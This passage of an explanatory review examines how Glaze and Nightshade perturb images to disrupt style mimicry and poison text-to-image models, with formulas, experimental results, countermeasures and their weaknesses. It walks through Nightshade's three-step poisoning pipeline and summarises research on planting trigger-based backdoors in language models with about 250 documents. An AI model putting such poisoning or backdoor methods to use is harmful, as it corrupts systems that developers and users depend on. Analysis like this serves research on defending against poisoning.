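Here x is the portrait, T the target style, Ω(x, T) the restyled copy and Φ the encoder. The budget p is normally 0.05, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. The formula closely resembles the one for Fawkes, but uses a restyled copy instead of another person's photograph and LPIPS instead of structural similarity.

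As in Fawkes, the penalty applies only above the budget. If α is 1,000, going from 0.05 to 0.06 adds a penalty of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, so the increase is worthwhile only if it lowers the squared distance between the features by more than 10. The larger α is, the more the budget acts like a fixed limit.

The search takes 500 gradient steps. On average, it took 1.2 minutes per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card and 7.3 minutes on an Intel i7 processor. Users of the released program can adjust two settings (Thacker, 2023). Render Quality sets how long the program searches, and a higher Intensity gives stronger protection but usually a more visible change.

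The result still looks like a charcoal portrait to a person, but its latent has moved towards that of the Pollock-like copy. A mimic downloads it with the artist's other works and captions them with phrases such as "a portrait of a woman" followed by the artist's name. These captions are accurate because the cloak hardly changes the content, so Glaze is a form of clean-label poisoning. In the tests, an automatic captioning program also described cloaked pictures correctly.

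During fine-tuning, the denoiser learns to associate the artist's name with the shifted latents. If the mimic then asks for a castle by this artist, the model draws one in the wrong style or a mixture of styles. Kotaku gives the example of Karla Ortiz, a painter who worked with the Glaze team. If a model has learned to associate her work with Van Gogh's style, a request for her style produces Van Gogh "or some hybrid". Shan and colleagues advise artists to cloak all their work towards the same target. If each picture had a different target, the shifts would probably cancel out in part.

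Shan and colleagues argue that even a small shift is useful, because a generator's output changes gradually. The mimic also needs pictures that pass as the artist's own, and a realistic portrait with patches of Van Gogh's thick brushwork would not pass.

### Tests with artists

Four working artists each gave the researchers between 26 and 34 unpublished pieces, and the researchers checked that none appeared in the public datasets used to train generators. They also took 30 pieces by each of 195 artists, including Monet and Van Gogh, from WikiArt, a dataset of labelled art. For each artist, they fine-tuned a base model on 80 per cent of the artist's pieces, then used it to generate five pictures from the caption of each remaining piece.

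Glaze's developers used two base models: DALL-E-mega, an open model based on OpenAI's first DALL-E, and Stable Diffusion. The Glaze paper gives the Stable Diffusion version as 2.1, but Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, report that the fine-tuning script they received from Glaze's developers used version 1.5. The two versions share an encoder, so the cloaks should affect both. But the script also copied styles from unprotected art less well than the one Hönig's group used, which makes any protection look more effective.

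For the main measure, artists looked at four original works and four generated pictures, then rated the protection's success on a five-point scale. The table gives the share who chose "successful" or "very successful". It also gives the genre shift, an automatic measure that uses CLIP to compare each generated picture with 40 art genres. A picture counts as shifted if the original artist's genre is not among CLIP's top three matches.

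| Base model and artists | Rated protection, no cloak | Rated protection, Glaze | Genre shift, no cloak | Genre shift, Glaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, current | 4.6% | 94.3% | 2.4% | 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion, historical | 4.2% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 96.0% |
| DALL-E-mega, current | 31.9% | 97.4% | 6.4% | 97.4% |
| DALL-E-mega, historical | 29.8% | 96.8% | 5.8% | 97.1% |

Across all artists, rated protection on Stable Diffusion rose from 4.6 per cent without a cloak to 93.3 per cent at a budget of 0.05, a level most surveyed artists said they would accept on their own work. Quadrupling the budget to 0.2 raised protection only to 96.1 per cent.

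Participants rated imitations of only 13 of the 199 artists (the four current artists and nine historical ones), while the genre measure covers all of them.

### What the measures count

Nearly a third of participants rated the protection as successful for DALL-E-mega pictures that had no protection. DALL-E-mega draws worse than Stable Diffusion, and a poor imitation counts as a failed one. The rating therefore combines pictures in the wrong style with pictures in the right style that have obvious flaws.

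Flawed pictures or the wrong style may each keep an artist from losing a commission to a mimic. The mimic might be able to repair flaws with a better generator or a clean-up tool, but repairing the style requires information that the model never learned. On Stable Diffusion, the rating was only 4.6 per cent for uncloaked art, so bad drawing by the base model can't be the main reason it rose to 93.3 per cent with cloaks. But cloaks can also make the pictures worse, and the rating doesn't show how much of the rise comes from that. Hönig and colleagues asked about quality and style separately in their tests.

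The participants may also have wanted Glaze to work. The researchers recruited them through artists' professional networks, and more than half said they were interested in measures such as joining a lawsuit against AI companies. But they did not approve everything they saw, or the score for uncloaked art would have been much higher.

The genre measure does not depend on anyone's sympathies. CLIP's mistakes can't explain the high scores, because its top three genres included the right one for 96.4 per cent of real WikiArt pieces and 94.2 per cent of digital art from ArtStation, a portfolio site. But a genre contains many personal styles, so the measure would record no protection if a cloak made a model replace one impressionist's style with another's. It could also count a picture as protected because CLIP assigned it to another genre, even if the picture kept the illustrator's line and palette.

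The genre measure is also a poor guide to quality, so Shan and colleagues treat it as a supplement. It recorded a shift of only about 6 per cent for the uncloaked DALL-E-mega pictures, while artists reported about 30 per cent protection for the same pictures. Because the two measures have different weaknesses, their agreement on Stable Diffusion is fairly good evidence that the cloaks changed the style rather than just spoiling the pictures. However, severe flaws might also cause CLIP to misclassify pictures.

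### Other encoders and uncloaked works

An artist can't know which encoder a mimic will use, so Shan and colleagues computed cloaks on one encoder and had the mimic train with another. The mimic's encoder was the kind used in Stable Diffusion, trained on ImageNet. The artist's was a VQ-VAE, an autoencoder that replaces each part of the latent with the nearest entry in a learned list. The researchers trained one VQ-VAE on ImageNet and another on photographs of celebrities' faces. Rated protection stayed above 90.2 per cent and genre shift above 94.0 per cent. Encouragingly, cloaks computed on an encoder trained only on faces could protect paintings, though all three encoders learned the same task, compressing and rebuilding pictures.

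Shan and colleagues also tested Glaze on Scenario.gg, a commercial service that trains a model on pictures a customer uploads. They used art by 4 current and 19 historical artists. Rated protection was 6 to 7 per cent when the art was uncloaked and about 92 per cent when it was cloaked. They did not know which model or training method the service used, but elsewhere in the paper they cite it as an example of work powered by Stable Diffusion. The service's encoder may therefore have been the one the cloaks were made for.

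Glaze's protection was still 87.2 per cent when the artist had cloaked only a quarter of the works in the mimic's training set. Fawkes lost most of its effect with a far smaller share of uncloaked pictures. Shan and colleagues attribute Glaze's result to the way the generator responds gradually, so that even a few cloaked pictures move the learned style slightly towards the target. The generated pictures did come closer to the artist's real style as the share of uncloaked work rose.

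This result assumes that the mimic trains on every picture, including the cloaked ones. A typical training set in these experiments held about 24 pictures, so a mimic who threw out the cloaked ones would have about 18 left, close to the 20 that are enough to copy a style. The mimic wouldn't need a detector to find many of the uncloaked pictures, because anything an artist posted before March 2023, when the researchers released Glaze, has no cloak.

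### Attempts to get around the cloak

In the countermeasure tests, the mimic had full knowledge of the algorithm and the encoder. The mimic first tried adding random noise to the cloaked art or compressing it as JPEG files before training. Protection, as rated by participants, dropped slightly but stayed at or above 87.4 per cent. Models trained on noisy pictures learned to produce noisy pictures, which participants counted as protected. When the mimic cleaned up the generated pictures with a denoising or upscaling program, protection was still at least 85.3 per cent, because flaws remained in detailed areas such as faces.

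These percentages show that the particular attacks produced poor imitations, but not that the cloak still worked after them. The noise may have spoiled the imitations instead. Shan and colleagues report no ratings for models trained on noisy but uncloaked art, which would have separated the two effects. Their mimic also cleaned up the pictures only after generating them. Hönig's group later used a different attack, cleaning the art itself before training.

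The researchers also tried the retraining method that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had used to defeat face cloaks. The mimic ran Glaze on many WikiArt pictures and trained the encoder to produce the same features for each picture with and without its cloak. An encoder trained only to do this could output zeros for every picture, so it also had to keep enough information to rebuild the pictures. Retraining the encoder changed the feature space, so the mimic then had to retrain the decoder and the denoiser to match.

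As the encoder became more resistant, the target style had less influence on the generated pictures, but the pictures got worse. Rated protection fell and then rose, and never went below 88.7 per cent. Face recognition doesn't have this trade-off, because a recogniser doesn't have to turn features back into a picture. The loss of quality may depend on who does the retraining, because a mimic has to adapt a finished generator to a new encoder, while a company building a base model could start with a resistant encoder and train everything else on top of it.

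Filtering out the cloaked pictures did not work well either. The mimic had 20 known originals by an artist and trained a program to flag anything that looked unlike them. Fewer than 65 per cent of the pictures it flagged were cloaked, and it found fewer than 53 per cent of the cloaked ones. This is a weak test, because the program was not trained on any cloaked pictures. Radiya-Dixit's group trained a detector on cloaked faces, and it found nearly all of them. A mimic can make similar training examples by running Glaze.

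A mimic can also generate many pictures and keep the best. To test this, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each prompt from models trained on cloaked art, and used CLIP to look for any in the artist's own genre. They found at least one only 4.3 per cent of the time. When shown the pictures CLIP placed in that genre, 94.1 per cent of participants still rated the protection as successful.

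The 4.3 per cent is surprisingly low. In the main test, about 4 per cent of generated pictures stayed in the artist's genre, and if these were spread evenly, nearly every batch of 100 would contain at least one. Unless the filter was stricter here, Glaze's failures must have been concentrated in a few artists or prompts, where nearly every picture stayed in the artist's genre. Shan and colleagues attribute the failures to unlucky random seeds, which would not produce that pattern.

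After Glaze was released, other people tried to defeat it, and Shan and colleagues examined the two attempts they considered most serious. One used PEZ, which works out a prompt from a single picture. The other repeatedly smoothed the pixels of cloaked art before training. The researchers concluded that Glaze withstood both, but supported this with example pictures instead of ratings.

### Limits the developers state

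Shan and colleagues acknowledge that Glaze gives the least protection to established artists, whose style has settled and whose earlier work other people already have. New cloaked work dilutes the old work only slowly. Among the artists surveyed who had work online, just over 40 per cent expected to add more than a quarter of their current total each year. If they cloaked all their new work, at least a fifth of their online work would be protected after one year. More than 81 per cent of artists said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less worried about someone copying their old style.

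The developers also warn on the Glaze website that the tool has little or no effect on styles that base models have already learned, such as Van Gogh's or impressionism. The figure for historical artists was still 93.3 per cent because the mimic in those tests fine-tuned a model on cloaked paintings, which damaged what the model had already learned about the artist. A real mimic could instead prompt the original base model for a Van Gogh.

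Glaze also protects some styles better than others, as its makers acknowledged according to TechCrunch, but the averages in the paper don't show this variation. The team later wrote on the Glaze website that smooth, flat-coloured art is more vulnerable to attempts to remove the cloak. The cloak is also easier to see on flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

The developers have never presented Glaze as permanent. In their conference talk, Shan and colleagues said they had considered two risks before the release: people could misunderstand the tool, and it was not future-proof. People had downloaded the free program a million times by July 2023, but its developers keep the code closed to make attacks harder to design. They accept Radiya-Dixit's argument that a later method could expose pictures that are safe today, and they offer Glaze to protect artists during the years that lawsuits and regulation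 may take.

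## How does Nightshade make a model learn the wrong concept?

Glaze is meant for training sets of a few dozen pictures, ideally with most of them cloaked. A company building a base model trains it on hundreds of millions of pictures, so one artist's cloaked work makes almost no difference. Nightshade is designed for these larger training sets. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues propose it as a way to discourage companies from scraping pictures whose owners have refused permission. Owners can join an opt-out list or use robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that automated programs should avoid. But companies can ignore both, and owners have no reliable way to find out. Nightshade is supposed to damage the models of companies that ignore a refusal. If a company trains a model on enough of the altered pictures, the model draws, for example, cats whenever a user asks for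 dogs.

### How many pictures teach a model about dogs?

Earlier research made such an attack look impractical. Shan and colleagues cite work in which the attacker had to poison at least 5 per cent of a classifier's training data to plant a backdoor, or 20 per cent to lower its overall accuracy. Even 1 per cent of a 600-million-image dataset is 6 million images. Clean-label attacks such as *Witches' Brew* needed only about 0.1 per cent, but each made the classifier mislabel just one photograph.

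Shan and colleagues argue that to change what a model learns about dogs, an attacker only has to outweigh the pictures it learns about dogs from, which are a tiny part of the whole dataset. They call this "concept sparsity" and measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of 600 million captioned images often used to train open generators. Counting every noun in the captions as a concept, they found that over 92 per cent of concepts appeared in less than 0.04 per cent of the captions, or fewer than 240,000 images each.

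A picture captioned "puppy" also teaches a model something about dogs, so the Nightshade paper includes a second count of the images linked to each concept, this time with related words included. CLIP's text encoder turned each word into a list of numbers, and two words counted as related if the Euclidean distance between their lists was below 4.8, a limit based on the distances between synonyms. Over 92 per cent of concepts were still each linked to less than 0.2 per cent of the images. The table gives examples from words that people often use in prompts. Its last column applies the percentages in the third column to 600 million images.

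| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with the word or a related one | Images linked to the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% | 19.7 million |
| night | 0.22% | 1.69% | 10.1 million |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% | 624,000 |
| fantasy | 0.040% | 0.047% | 282,000 |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% | 216,000 |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% | 72,000 |

Concepts are therefore sparse as a share of the dataset, but some still have many training images. Shan and colleagues write that a concept generally has thousands. That may be right for rarer words, but the words in the table have between 72,000 and nearly 20 million. "Dog" appears in about 600,000 captions, or 0.1 per cent of the total.

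### A crude version with wrong captions

Before building Nightshade, Shan and colleagues tried dirty-label poisoning. To make a model draw cats when prompted with "dog", they paired pictures of cats with captions that mentioned dogs but not cats. They did this for 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles).

The researchers first added the mismatched pairs to the training data of a small model trained from scratch on 1 million images. With 500 pairs for a concept, 77 per cent of the pictures the model generated for that concept showed something else, as classified by CLIP, and with 1,000 pairs, 92 per cent did. Three large pretrained models needed about as many pairs. When the researchers continued training them on new data, 750 pairs gave a success rate of 85 per cent, and 1,000 gave over 90 per cent.

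Styles were easier to corrupt than objects, probably because a style shows in the whole picture and an object only in part of it. Among 15 objects compared, those that appeared less often in the training data were easier to corrupt. Counting an object's name together with related words predicted this better than counting the name alone, which supports the idea that the poison competes with everything the model learns about a concept.

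### From dog to cat in three steps

An owner can't know which websites a company will scrape, so most poisoned pictures may never reach a training set. Those that do have to be as effective as possible, and they also have to get past filters that look for mismatched captions. To corrupt "dog" with cats, Nightshade works as follows:

1. **Choose the captions.** The program starts with real photographs of dogs and their captions. It uses a text encoder to compare each caption with the word "dog", and ranks the captions by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. This favours captions that are mainly about a dog over ones that mention a dog in passing. The program then picks at random from the 5,000 highest-ranked captions, so that a defender can't reproduce the selection.
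2. **Generate the anchors.** It asks an open image generator for "a photo of a cat", once for each chosen caption. These pictures are called anchor images. For an art style, the prompt asks for a painting in that style.
3. **Perturb the photographs.** It pairs the photograph that belongs to each caption with one of the anchors, and looks for a perturbation that gives the dog nearly the same features as the cat.

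In the third step, the program minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x, x + δ) − p, 0)

where x is the photograph of the dog, xᵃ is the generated cat and F is the generator's encoder. This is the Glaze formula with a picture of something else in place of the restyled copy. The budget p is 0.07, compared with 0.05 for Glaze. The search takes 500 gradient steps, or 94 seconds per picture on a Titan RTX graphics card.

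The result looks like a photograph of a dog and has a correct caption, but its latent resembles a cat's. During training, the denoiser can lower its error on such pictures by learning to associate "dog" with cat-like latents. If enough of the training data contains such pictures, a prompt such as "a dog running in snow" produces an image of a cat running in snow.

Retraining the feature extractor defeated the single-picture attack by Shafahi and colleagues, and retraining the encoder would undo this effect too. But Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* that developers usually keep the encoder fixed, even when they train the rest of the model from scratch. The denoiser therefore receives cat-like features for the poisoned dog throughout training.

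Shan and colleagues also tried poisoning concepts with Glaze. This took about 800 pictures, nearly as many as the dirty-label attack, whereas Nightshade needs about 100. They attribute Nightshade's advantage to the consistency of its images and captions. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, and their captions are often vague, so the changes that training on them makes to the model's parameters partly cancel out. Nightshade's captions all focus on dogs and its anchors are all typical cats, so the changes add up.

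Sign-matched pixel changes are stronger than random ones for the same reason. If every picture moved the parameters equally far, 100 pictures pushing in one direction would have about as much effect as 10,000 pushing in unrelated directions. Real photographs of dogs have a lot in common, so their effects cancel out much less than unrelated pushes would, and the actual advantage of pushing in one direction is smaller.

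### Results on four models

Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch and updated three existing ones.

| Model | Earlier training data | Clean images in the test | Earlier or current clean images related to each concept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC, a latent diffusion model | None | 1 million | 2,260 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | About 600 million | 100,000 | 986,000 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Over 600 million | 100,000 | 986,000 |
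| DeepFloyd | About 600 million | 100,000 | 986,000 |

(The average of 986,000 covers the three existing models together. The appendix to the paper gives the size of the updates as 50,000 images instead of 100,000.)

The Nightshade researchers generated 1,000 pictures for each poisoned concept and had CLIP match each picture to one of the objects or styles in the test. They counted the attack as successful if CLIP chose anything other than the requested concept. With unpoisoned models, CLIP chose a different concept less than 8 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked 185 people how accurately the prompt described the pictures.

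Fifty poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent, and 200 gave more than 84 per cent. Both measures count any failure to draw a dog as a success, whether the model draws a cat or a shapeless animal. But in the paper's examples, the intended replacement is recognisable once there are about 100 poisoned pictures. Many of the generated pictures that still counted as correct were flawed, including a dog with six legs. Participants considered 40 per cent of these correct pictures usable when the model had trained on 25 poisoned pictures, and 20 per cent when it had trained on 50.

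The attack also worked on prompts that put the concept in a new context. With 200 poisoned pictures, it succeeded on 89 to 91 per cent of the pictures Stable Diffusion XL generated for prompts such as "a blue dog" or "back view of a dog". For prompts of more than 30 words, the attack's success rate was still above 80 per cent.

In these results, the attacker computes the perturbation with an unpoisoned copy of the target model. When the researchers used one of the other three models as a surrogate, 200 poisoned pictures gave success rates of 72 to 90 per cent, compared with 87 to 96 per cent for a matching model. Stable Diffusion XL was the best surrogate, with 85 to 90 per cent on the others. Some of this transfer is unsurprising because, according to Ding and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2 uses the same encoder as version 1, and Stable Diffusion XL uses a retrained encoder of the same design.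 The 79 to 90 per cent on DeepFloyd is stronger evidence that the attack transfers between models, because DeepFloyd's architecture differs more.

### Spread to related words

Shan and colleagues found that a model poisoned on "dog" also failed to draw puppies and huskies, so a developer couldn't avoid the damage by replacing "dog" with "big puppy" in every prompt. They measured how far the damage spread in Stable Diffusion XL, using distances between words in the text encoder's feature space. The table shows how often the model failed to draw a concept, by its distance from the poisoned one.

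| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The text encoder, which also stays fixed during training, gives "dog" and "puppy" similar numbers. The denoiser receives the prompt only as these numbers, so what it learns for one word partly carries over to the other. The 5 to 6 per cent for distant concepts is within the error rate of unpoisoned models, so poisoning one concept leaves most others intact.

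The damage can also reach phrases that are far from the concept in this space but often appear together with it. Poisoning "fantasy art" changed what the model drew for "a painting by Michael Whelan", a fantasy artist, but not its version of Van Gogh's style. In a larger test, the researchers poisoned the art styles that 195 artists are known for. With 200 poisoned pictures per style, each of the four models failed on at least 91 per cent of prompts that gave only an artist's name. A group of artists could therefore disrupt imitations of one another's work by poisoning the name of a style they share.

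*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes a similar side effect in an attack that makes Stable Diffusion produce unsafe pictures for a harmless prompt. The attack also affects prompts that the attacker did not choose, so the spread doesn't seem to be unique to Nightshade. The study measures how similar two prompts are by comparing the pictures an unpoisoned model draws for them, rather than their words.

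### Poisoning many concepts at once

Attacks on different concepts can work in the same model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" with cats and "fantasy art" with impressionism, a prompt containing both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. With many more attacks, the model also began to fail on unpoisoned concepts. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion XL with 100 poisoned pictures per concept. The alignment score uses CLIP to measure how well pictures match their prompts. Higher alignment scores and lower FID scores are better.

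| Model | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| No concepts poisoned | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 concepts poisoned | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 concepts poisoned | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 concepts poisoned | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, the model did worse than a much older generator, even on prompts as general as "a person". With 500 or more, its pictures looked like random noise.

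This took many poisoned images, however. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each takes 25,000 images, which would be a fifth of the data if the update also contained 100,000 clean images. LD-CC, the model trained from scratch, needed 500 poisoned concepts to reach a similar state, and its 50,000 poisoned images made up about 5 per cent of the training data. The same share of a 600-million-image dataset would be 30 million images, so concept sparsity doesn't make it easy to destroy a whole base model.

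Ding and colleagues, from the same Chicago group, tried to explain the collapse. They describe training as matching a map of words to a map of pictures, so that neighbours on one map stay neighbours on the other. A model can adapt to a single wrong match, such as "bird" with chandeliers. But if hundreds of words have unrelated matches, words with similar meanings have to lead to very different pictures, and no simple rule fits them all. They prove that the difficulty of the matching, as they define it, grows with the number of poisoned concepts. They conjecture that a practical model then breaks down, and support this with experiments.

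In one experiment, Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 images, with 40 poisoned pictures for each of up to 500 concepts. At 500 concepts, the poison was 40 per cent of the data, an even larger share than in the Nightshade test. The model's pictures of seashells and balloons became incoherent, although neither concept had been poisoned. Its cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that the model links to a given word, turned from recognisable outlines into scattered noise. Clean-label poisoning had to reach more concepts than dirty-label poisoning to do the same damage. The only practical remedy they found was to go back to a copy of the model saved before the attack. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) treats the collapse as an obstacle for attackers too, because it spoils attempts to plant many backdoors in one generator.

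### Filters and new captions

Shan and colleagues tested whether a developer who knows how Nightshade works could remove the poisoned pictures or make them harmless. They used 300 poisoned pictures per concept.

One filter discards pictures with an unusually high training loss, since a latent that doesn't fit its caption should be hard for a clean model to predict. It found only 47 per cent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the clean ones, because many ordinary web images also have odd captions or contents. With the remaining 159 poisoned pictures, the attack's success rate fell by less than 5 per cent.

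The researchers also report that 73 per cent of the flagged pictures were poisoned. This figure depends on the share of poisoned pictures in the test. With 300 poisoned pictures among 100,000 clean ones, the same filter would flag 141 poisoned pictures and 10,000 clean ones, so only 1.4 per cent of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

Another filter uses a CLIP-type model to check whether each picture matches its caption. Developers already use such filters to clean web data, and this one caught 89 per cent of the mismatched pairs in the dirty-label attack. It caught only 47 per cent of Nightshade's pictures, and removing them lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4 per cent. The perturbation transfers poorly from the generator's encoder to a model that learned to match pictures with text, which helps the attacker here. Shan and colleagues accept that a developer might train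 a matching model that reacts to the perturbation more like the generator does.

The researchers also used BLIP, an automatic captioning program, to replace all the captions. BLIP recognised the dogs as dogs, so the new captions still contained the poisoned word, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 per cent. New captions would repair the dirty-label attack, which relies on wrong captions, but Nightshade's captions are already correct.

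The researchers also could not reliably find the poisoned pictures by looking for concepts that had suddenly become more common. The frequency of many concepts varies by more than 30 per cent between two random samples of 500,000 web images, and adding 300 poisoned pictures changed the frequency of most concepts in LD-CC's data by less than that. A search for pictures with unusual training gradients found less than 32 per cent of the poisoned ones.

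Other researchers had more success with a filter that works in the generator's own feature space. *SoK* (2024), a security study of models that combine text and images, tested three filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on photographs of dogs that Nightshade had perturbed towards cats. Filtering by training loss again did badly, but comparing features from Stable Diffusion caught every poisoned picture, which makes sense because Nightshade works by changing those features. Whether the filter is practical on millions of pictures also depends on how many clean ones it rejects. Researchers have since built dedicated detectors, such as LightShed.

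Shan and colleagues argue that detection would not defeat Nightshade's purpose, because if a company finds poisoned pictures and leaves them out of its training data, the pictures' owners get what they asked for. This argument fails if the company can instead clean the pictures and train on them.

### Would 100 pictures be enough for a full-sized base model?

Shan and colleagues present Nightshade as evidence that even models trained on billions of images are vulnerable to about 100 poisoned ones. Their own measurements suggest that this depends on how the developer trains the model. They added clean images related to a concept to LD-CC's training data and measured how many poisoned images were needed for a 90 per cent success rate. The number needed grew linearly with the number of related clean images and averaged 2 per cent of that number.

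The three larger models had already seen an average of 986,000 related images per concept. Two per cent of that is about 19,700 poisoned pictures, roughly 200 times the advertised number. This figure extrapolates far beyond the test conditions, to training a model of that kind from scratch. The 2 per cent is a rough average even for LD-CC. Two per cent of 2,260 related images is 45 poisoned pictures, but 50 produced a success rate of only 70 to 80 per cent. A larger model might also learn more from each picture, which would lower the number needed.

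By the 2 per cent rule, corrupting a concept in LAION-Aesthetic would take about 1,400 poisoned pictures for "alien", 12,500 for "dragon" and 390,000 for "portrait". An illustrator could not supply that many alone. Shan and colleagues suggest that copyright owners coordinate, and give the example of Disney poisoning pictures of Cinderella. A character's name is a sensible target because probably far fewer clean pictures are labelled with it than with a common noun.

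Even 19,700 pictures are only about 0.003 per cent of 600 million, so sparsity still makes the attack much easier than the older percentages implied. But the pictures all have to concern the same concept. Carlini's team could have controlled 40,000 LAION-400M images for $60 a year. If those images are as varied as the ones in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 66 of them would relate to a typical concept in the Nightshade tests.

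In the tests on the three larger models, the poisoned images competed with far fewer clean ones. The models had already been trained on 986,000 related images, but these made up only about 0.16 per cent of their training data. A random update of 100,000 images would therefore contain about 164 related ones, fewer than the 200 poisoned images the researchers added.

The update seems to matter more than the earlier training. The larger models had seen over 400 times as many related images as LD-CC, yet the dirty-label attack needed about 1,000 pairs to reach a 90 per cent success rate on both. Nightshade needed 50 to 200 poisoned images, far fewer than 19,700. But the 2 per cent rule would give only 3 if just the 164 new images counted, so earlier training may still offer some protection.

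The damage can last through further training on clean images. Shan and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 pictures, then trained it on another 200,000 clean images, and the attack's success rate fell only to 84 per cent. An attacker with a few hundred pictures could therefore realistically target a company that regularly makes small updates. If a company added 100 million images at once, about 164,000 would relate to a typical concept, so poisoning 2 per cent of them would take about 3,300 pictures.

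Summaries of Nightshade often leave out this distinction. In the experiments where tens of images had a strong effect, the model was training on at most 1 million images, but *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) links the effect of "tens of samples" to the small number of images per concept in datasets such as LAION-Aesthetic.

Research on language models, however, suggests that poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, states this as a general finding. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document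 began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and random words. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data.

That rule probably doesn't extend to Nightshade. The backdoor's trigger is a phrase that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so adding clean text does almost nothing to counteract the poison. Nightshade has to teach the model that "dog" means cat while every clean picture of a dog teaches it the correct meaning. Souly and colleagues also warn that they studied a narrow set of backdoors, and that other behaviours may take more data.

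*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports a result that fits this explanation. The attacker poisons captions so that a CLIP model misreads one chosen picture, and success levels off at 35 poisoned samples. Like a rare trigger, a single picture has little clean data to compete with the poison. If this explanation is right, poisoning an invented word or a little-known artist's name should take a small, nearly constant number of pictures, while the number needed for "dog" should grow with the dataset.

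### Feature collision, Glaze and Nightshade compared

Nightshade, Glaze and the attack in *Poison Frogs* all perturb a picture to bring its features close to another's while limiting the visible change. They differ mainly in the choice of that second picture and in how much clean data counteracts the altered pictures.

| | Feature collision (*Poison Frogs*) | Glaze | Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|
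| Objective | ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖² | ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + LPIPS penalty above 0.05 | ‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + LPIPS penalty above 0.07 |
| What the features match | One chosen test photograph | The same artwork in another style | A generated picture of another concept |
| Who trains on the pictures | Someone retraining a classifier | A mimic fine-tuning a generator on one artist's work | A company training or updating a base model |
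| Share of the data altered | 1 of 1,801 images when only the last layer is retrained; about 0.1% when all layers are | All of the artist's pictures in the main test; 87.2% rated protection with a quarter | 0.05 to 0.2% of a 100,000-image update; about 2% of the related clean images when training from scratch |
| What fails | The label of the chosen photograph | Imitations of the artist's style by the fine-tuned model | Pictures of the concept and related ones, for every user |

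## How invisible are the changes?

Shan and colleagues describe Nightshade's poisoned pictures as "visually identical" to the originals, and they make a similar claim for Glaze. Both programs limit the change to an image as measured by LPIPS (to 0.07 for Nightshade and 0.05 for Glaze), but LPIPS only approximates human judgement, so the claims need evidence from human viewers.

### Why the measures disagree

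A per-pixel measure and LPIPS can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Suppose someone brightens every pixel in one copy of a photograph by 10 levels, and in another copy alternately raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by 6 levels. The brightening is the larger change by the per-pixel measure. The alternating pattern will probably have the higher LPIPS score, because the features LPIPS compares respond more to edges and textures than to overall brightness.

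Real protections can also rank differently on the two measures. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a perturbation for each of 300 artworks. One method used the same settings for all artworks from the same source. Its per-pixel limit averaged 8.0 levels and its mean LPIPS was 0.177. Another method gave each artwork the strongest perturbation that stayed under a common LPIPS limit. Its average per-pixel limit was higher, at 9.0 levels, but its mean LPIPS was lower, at 0.135. One likely reason is that the second method used large pixel changes mainly on pictures where they raised LPIPS less.

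LPIPS can also miss a conspicuous change because it averages over the whole picture. If noise in a patch of sky scores 0.5 locally, and the patch covers a tenth of an otherwise unchanged picture, the whole picture scores about 0.05. That is within Glaze's budget, even if the noise is obvious.

### Flat colour and busy texture

Ahn, Ahn and colleagues (2024) note in *Imperceptible Protection against Style Imitation from Diffusion Models* that people are much more sensitive to noise in smooth areas than in textured ones. In a clear sky, neighbouring pixels may all have a value of 200, so raising one by 8 and lowering the next by 8 creates a difference of 16 where there was none. In a photograph of gravel, neighbouring pixels may already differ by 60, and the same change makes the difference 76 or 44, which still looks like gravel.

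Changes are nearly as easy to see on smooth gradients as on flat colour. If a background rises from level 100 to level 200 over 500 pixels, it changes by one level every five pixels. A jump of 8 levels between neighbouring pixels therefore equals the normal change over 40 pixels. A per-pixel limit of 8 allows the same change in the sky, the gravel and the gradient.

### What artists would post

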